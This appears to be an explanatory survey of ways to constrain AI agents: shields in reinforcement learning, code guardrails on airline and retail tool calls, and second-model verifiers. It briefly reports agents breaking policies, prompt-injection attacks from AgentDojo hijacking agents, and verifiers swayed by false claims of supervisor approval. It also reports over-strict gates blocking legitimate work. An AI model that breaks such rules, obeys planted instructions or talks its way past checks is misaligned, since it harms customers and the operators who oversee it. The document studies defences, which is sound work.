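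Most of the remaining errors came from perception. Averaged over three model sizes, the agent failed to record the scene correctly in about 2.3 percent of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks. It had a usable record but missed the goal in only 1.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks. In a typical mistake, the agent overlooked a fork that blended into the tabletop, so the planner couldn't pick it up. A reward machine likewise can't respond to coffee that its sensor missed.

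These results don't show how explicit planning compares with reward training. The direct policies had no training on these tasks, whereas the planner received a correct action model and goals already translated into symbols. A network trained by reward in the same homes might have performed much closer to the planner.

*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) uses a simulator to find out what each action does, so nobody has to write an action model by hand. A vision-language model still turns images into symbolic facts, and a standard search finds the plan. This system also outperformed models that planned directly, although people still had to supply the types of fact it could record.

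### Learning the rules and the movements separately

A system can also learn its explicit rules from examples. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, gave their system, BISON, 200 demonstrations of a robot arm handling three objects. BISON works backwards from the goal of each demonstration to find what had to be true before each action, then replaces the particular objects with variables. One of the rules for a simple delivery task amounts to this:

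    if the robot is holding x, the robot is at place p,
       and the goal is to have x at p:
        put x down at p

The rule applies to any object and any place, so it doesn't depend on how many objects there are. A small neural network turns each action the rules select into arm movements.

In tests with one to ten objects, BISON succeeded in 79 percent of attempts on average, ranging from 54 to 99 percent across environments. When tested without the arm, the rules could solve problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute. Many of the failures with the arm happened because the network, while carrying out a rule's action, got into positions unlike those in the demonstrations. BISON learned from demonstrations rather than reward, and people supplied its vocabulary of facts and actions, so it had an advantage over a network that has to discover the relevant condition from scores alone.

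## Explicit checks placed around a learned policy

A check between an airline's AI agent and the booking database can block the cancellation of a partly flown booking, whatever led the agent to attempt it. Any guarantee then comes from the check, and the network may remain as unpredictable as before.

In reinforcement learning, a shield blocks or replaces actions that an explicit safety model forbids. It can work from the first training step, whereas an agent trained with a penalty usually has to commit some violations before it learns to avoid them.

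### Building a shield

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that builds shields and connects them to standard training software in five steps.

1. A person writes a model of the dangerous part of the environment. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.
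2. The person specifies what must not happen, such as a robot entering lava, and sets a threshold for acceptable risk.
3. A program calculates the risk of every action a in every situation s:

        risk(s, a) = sum over next situations s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable risk from s′)

4. At each step of training or use, the shield looks up the agent's situation and permits only actions whose risk is within the threshold. It either hides the other actions from the agent or waits for the agent to choose and replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one.
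5. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky.

Suppose a robot is crossing ice beside lava. If it walks along the edge, it has a 0.1 chance of sliding into the lava and otherwise reaches dry ground. If it walks one row farther from the lava, it has a 0.1 chance of sliding to the edge, where its best move has a risk of 0.1, so the risk of this route is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With a risk threshold of 0.05, the shield permits only the second route.

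Hiding actions requires a learning method that can work with a restricted list of actions. Replacing actions works with any method but can bias learning, because the agent may receive a reward for an action it didn't choose.

### Training with and without a shield

Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded and unshielded agents in two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent crossed slippery squares near lava. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. Unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards, but they fell in throughout training.

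In the second world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed the opponent would always make the move that was worst for the agent. Shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while unshielded agents never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

The shielded agents had a large advantage in knowledge because the software generated each safety model directly from the grid world, so the model matched the environment exactly. The unshielded agents had to discover the dangers by trial and error. The software also has to list every situation individually, which limits it to small environments.

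### Limiting the risk of a whole attempt

A risk threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent can repeatedly take a gamble with a 5 percent risk of disaster, a 5 percent threshold permits it every time. After 20 gambles, the chance of at least one disaster is 64 percent.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this problem by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole attempt. The agent observes the remaining budget and, whenever it acts, assigns a new budget to each situation that might follow. The probability-weighted average of these new budgets can't exceed the old one, and no situation can get less than the lowest risk achievable from there.

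For example, suppose the budget is 5 percent and the agent can choose between a safe action and a gamble with a 2 percent risk. Surviving one gamble leaves a budget of (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 3.1 percent. Surviving a second leaves 1.1 percent. That isn't enough to take a third gamble with certainty, but the agent is allowed to take it with a probability of about 54 percent, which brings the total risk to 5 percent.

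Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe situation stays within the budget, both during and after training. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, correct probabilities for everything that affects safety, and at least one course of action that stays within the budget. The designer doesn't need to know where the rewards are.

The shielded agents stayed within their limits in every test. One test used a version of Pac-Man with a 1 percent limit. Its safety model covered more than 100,000 combinations of positions and directions but left out the coins. Shielded agents learned more slowly than unconstrained ones, especially when the safe route was a long detour. Agents trained with two standard constrained methods seemed to learn the limits, but neither method produced good rewards in every environment.

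*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes another shield, which uses a learned estimate of future costs instead of a model. It guarantees a limit only on the expected cost, so individual attempts can far exceed that limit. The guarantee also weakens as the estimate becomes less accurate, so it depends on how well a network has learned, which is the kind of uncertainty a shield is supposed to remove.

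### Checking an agent's tool calls

An airline can't build this kind of shield for a whole conversation, because nobody can write down the probability of everything a customter might type. But its agent can change a booking only through a tool, and a check on that tool only needs to test whether the requested change is allowed now, without predicting the conversation. Such a check is called a symbolic guardrail. It is ordinary code that compares a tool call with stated rules before the call runs.

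Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that code could enforce 74 percent of the requirements for three agents: 42 of 51 for the τ²-Bench airline agent, 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant. Simple checks were enough for 95 percent of the enforceable requirements. For example, before a cancellation, code can compare the customer's ID with the booking's owner, or show a fixed confirmation request instead of relying on the model to ask.

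The 74 percent figure applies to narrow agents with clear rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found only seven with rules precise enough to check. One sales benchmark expected an agent to refuse a question about a potential customer on privacy grounds and to answer a nearly identical one. The medical benchmark had no suitable policy, so the researchers had language models generate one. They left out ten of its enforceable rules, including some about dosage units for particular drugs, because they had no medical expert to supply the details.

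### Violations and task success

Agents that had the rules only in their prompts broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, on the airline tasks. An agent that wrote its own database requests had the highest, on medical tasks designed to provoke violations. Giving that agent eight purpose-built tools cut its rate to 62 percent before the researchers added any guardrails.

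The guardrails blocked all such violations without making the agents less successful.

| Agent | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 with eight tools | 59% | 67% |

Only the car and medical improvements were statistically significant. When a guardrail blocks a call, it returns an error message that identifies the broken rule, and the agent can try something else. Without the guardrail, the agent might have made the forbidden change and ended the conversation. The guardrails also blocked few calls that a correct solution would need, because they enforced rules the agents already had to follow.

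### Requirements that code could not enforce

Hong and colleagues found four recurring themes among the remaining 26 percent of requirements. Some concern tone, such as a medical assistant staying neutral. Others forbid the agent from inventing information. A third group sets the order of steps, such as asking who the customer is before asking about the trip. The last group depends on common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but customers can ask in countless ways.

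A company can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can check. For example, it could block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". Code can enforce this perfectly, but a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" would get nothing. A company can also split the work among several agents to enforce the order of steps, which requires redesigning the system.

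### Turning a written policy into checks

Writing guardrails by hand takes time, and the rules may change. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates much of this work. A language model reads each sentence of a written policy and proposes rules. Each rule has a condition, a list of tools it applies to and the sentence it came from. The model must choose conditions, such as "some part of the trip has been flown", from a fixed vocabulary, and people write the code that tests each one. The model reads the policy five times, and a program keeps only the rules that win a majority vote.

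When the agent calls a tool, the resulting gate allows or blocks the call in microseconds, without calling a language model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent's claim that the customer has agreed has no effect. Each confirmation covers only one attempted change, and the agent has to ask again before retrying.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-Bench with Gemma 4 26B, a model much smaller than the leading ones. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules.

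| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes made to the database | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Part of the reduction depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8 percent for the airline and 13.6 percent for retail, but the gate still reduces violations substantially.

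The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, which casts doubt on the rise in completed tasks. A separate study of τ²-Bench found that 24 of the 50 airline tasks require a refusal, so an agent that refused every request could complete up to 48 percent of them. When Yu and colleagues used the gate with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded in 117 of 250 conversations (46.8 percent) but made only 28 changes, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change. In retail, where nearly every task requires a change, the gate cut violations without reducing activity much, but it didn't improve task success.

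The researchers all work for Corners, a company that has not released the system's code. They did publish the rules and the hand-written checker, so outsiders can inspect much of the evidence.

### Faults in the extracted rules

The language model's proposed rules were often unusable. The table counts faults in the proposals from all five readings, so it includes repeats.

| Fault | Airline, 79 proposals | Retail, 53 proposals |
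| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies to all tools when it should cover only some | 11 | 2 |
| Needs a detail that the tool doesn't receive | 8 | 1 |
| Needs another tool that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
| Demands confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| All structural faults | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The last type of fault would have stopped every retail conversation. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, by email address or by name and postcode. The proposed rule blocked all tools, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had done this.

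A program can find all these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, then repair or reject the rule. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger language model made similar mistakes. One of its rules blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer logged in, although the airline has no login tool.

Comparing an extracted rule with the agent's tools doesn't show whether the rule matches the policy. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule forbade payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. In the successful ones, the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests.

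The gate and the hand-written checker shared a subtler mistake. The airline's policy says that basic economy flights "cannot be modified", but another clause allows those passengers to change cabin. The gate blocked these permitted upgrades, and the checker counted them as violations. They made up only 10 of the 234 violations counted without the gate, but they show that an independent checker can repeat a gate's error.

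### Missing rules, wrong facts and lost usefulness

A gate enforces only the rules it is given, and it produces no error message when one is missing. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 involved two rules that the language model had failed to extract. One restricted where refunds may go, and the other forbade exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written checker also missed some violations of these rules at first, and correcting it raised the measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3 to 6.9 percent.

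A correct rule can also fail when the facts it relies on are wrong, as it would with an out-of-date "flown" field. In a test with office files, a rule allowed the agent to delete only files the user had named. One user asked the agent to delete file 11 in a request that also contained a numbered list. The gate blocked the deletion of file 11 but treated a list number as the name of file 1, and the agent deleted file 1 instead.

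The office files were part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. Yu and colleagues wrote security policies for its four settings, all of which roughly limited the agent to acting on people, accounts and files that the user had named. In banking, the agent could also pay anyone already in the account's history.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with gate |
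| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office files and email | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team chat | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In team chat, users often ask an agent to read a message and act on what it finds, such as opening a link that a colleague posted. An attack follows the same pattern, so the gate blocks both and makes the agent almost useless. In banking, users usually name the person they want to pay, so the gate reduced the agent's usefulness much less. The attack success rate there was zero, but in 8 of 288 attacked tasks the agent still sent an unrequested payment to someone in the account's history, which the policy permitted.

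A gate guarantees only that no call forbidden by the coded rules will run, given the recorded facts. This guarantee is useful for an airline's rule about part-flown bookings, where the condition is in a database field and a wrongful cancellation costs money. It is much less useful when the code has to replace a judgement about what a user wants.

### A second language model as the checker

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) use a second language model for such judgements. Before each change to the database, this verifier checks the policy and the conversation to determine whether the agent has met each requirement. If not, it blocks the change and returns instructions for the agent's next step. The researchers compared it with ToolGuard, a set of code checks that could look up records but not read the conversation. The table shows the share of airline tasks that each agent completed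 in all four attempts.

| Agent | No checks | ToolGuard's code | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With the verifier, all three agents refused in every attempt at the 24 tasks that required refusal. The verifier blocked 37 to 58 percent of attempted changes, while ToolGuard blocked 71 to 79 percent, including many legitimate ones. Asking GPT 5.4 to review its own actions against the same rules raised its score only to 50 percent, so a separate verifier seems to add something that self-review does not.

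Kang and colleagues classify 29 of 43 airline requirements as dependent on the conversation or on earlier tool results. Hong and colleagues give code different information, so their finding that code can enforce 42 of 51 does not necessarily conflict with this. Their guardrails can track earlier tool calls and request confirmation themselves. ToolGuard's poor results are therefore weak evidence against code checks in general.

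The verifier can still make mistakes, and Kang and colleagues say it offers no guarantee. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the share of refusal tasks that GPT 5.4 handled correctly in all four attempts fell from 100 to 87.5 percent. It was 75 percent without the verifier.

Yu and colleagues' audit of their checker shows that a model and code can make different mistakes. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge about 160 database changes that their code had already classified, and Claude disagreed with the code on 77. In 30 of these cases, Claude had the facts wrong. It objected to seven cabin changes because the agent hadn't checked whether any flights had been flown, although every flight was still in the future. Most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the confirmation rule, but Claude also found three violations that the code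 had missed.

A verifier also takes more time and computation to run. Yu and colleagues built their own version of Kang's verifier and found no significant difference in task success between it and their gate. Conversations took 74 percent longer on average with the verifier, which made 347 model calls in 250 conversations. With a smaller verifier that a company could run on its own computers, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts was 16 percent, compared with 32 percent for the gate. The gate's developers ran this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

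### Checking the steps before the tool call

Both kinds of check can act too late if the rules govern the whole conversation. A telecom agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer to change a setting and confirm that it worked, all without changing anything itself. In Kang, Yu and Hwang's *POLICYGUIDE* (2026), a verifier follows a chart of the required steps and advises the agent before each reply to the customer. With this guidance, GPT 5.4 completed 61 percent of telecom tasks in all four attempts, compared with 19 percent alone and 20 percent with the earlier verifier.

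Giving the agent the chart without the verifier helped much less. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the agent scored 25 percent alone, 32.5 percent with the chart in its instructions and 67.5 percent with the full system. The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation and in most cases is only advice. The system blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but the agent can make the change by immediately trying again.

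An airline could require every change to pass both code checks and a verifier. If a customer's arguments led the verifier to approve cancelling a part-flown booking, the code would still block it. The verifier could catch problems that code can't assess, such as compensation nobody had requested. This keeps the code's guarantee, but a mistaken rejection by either check would block a legitimate change.
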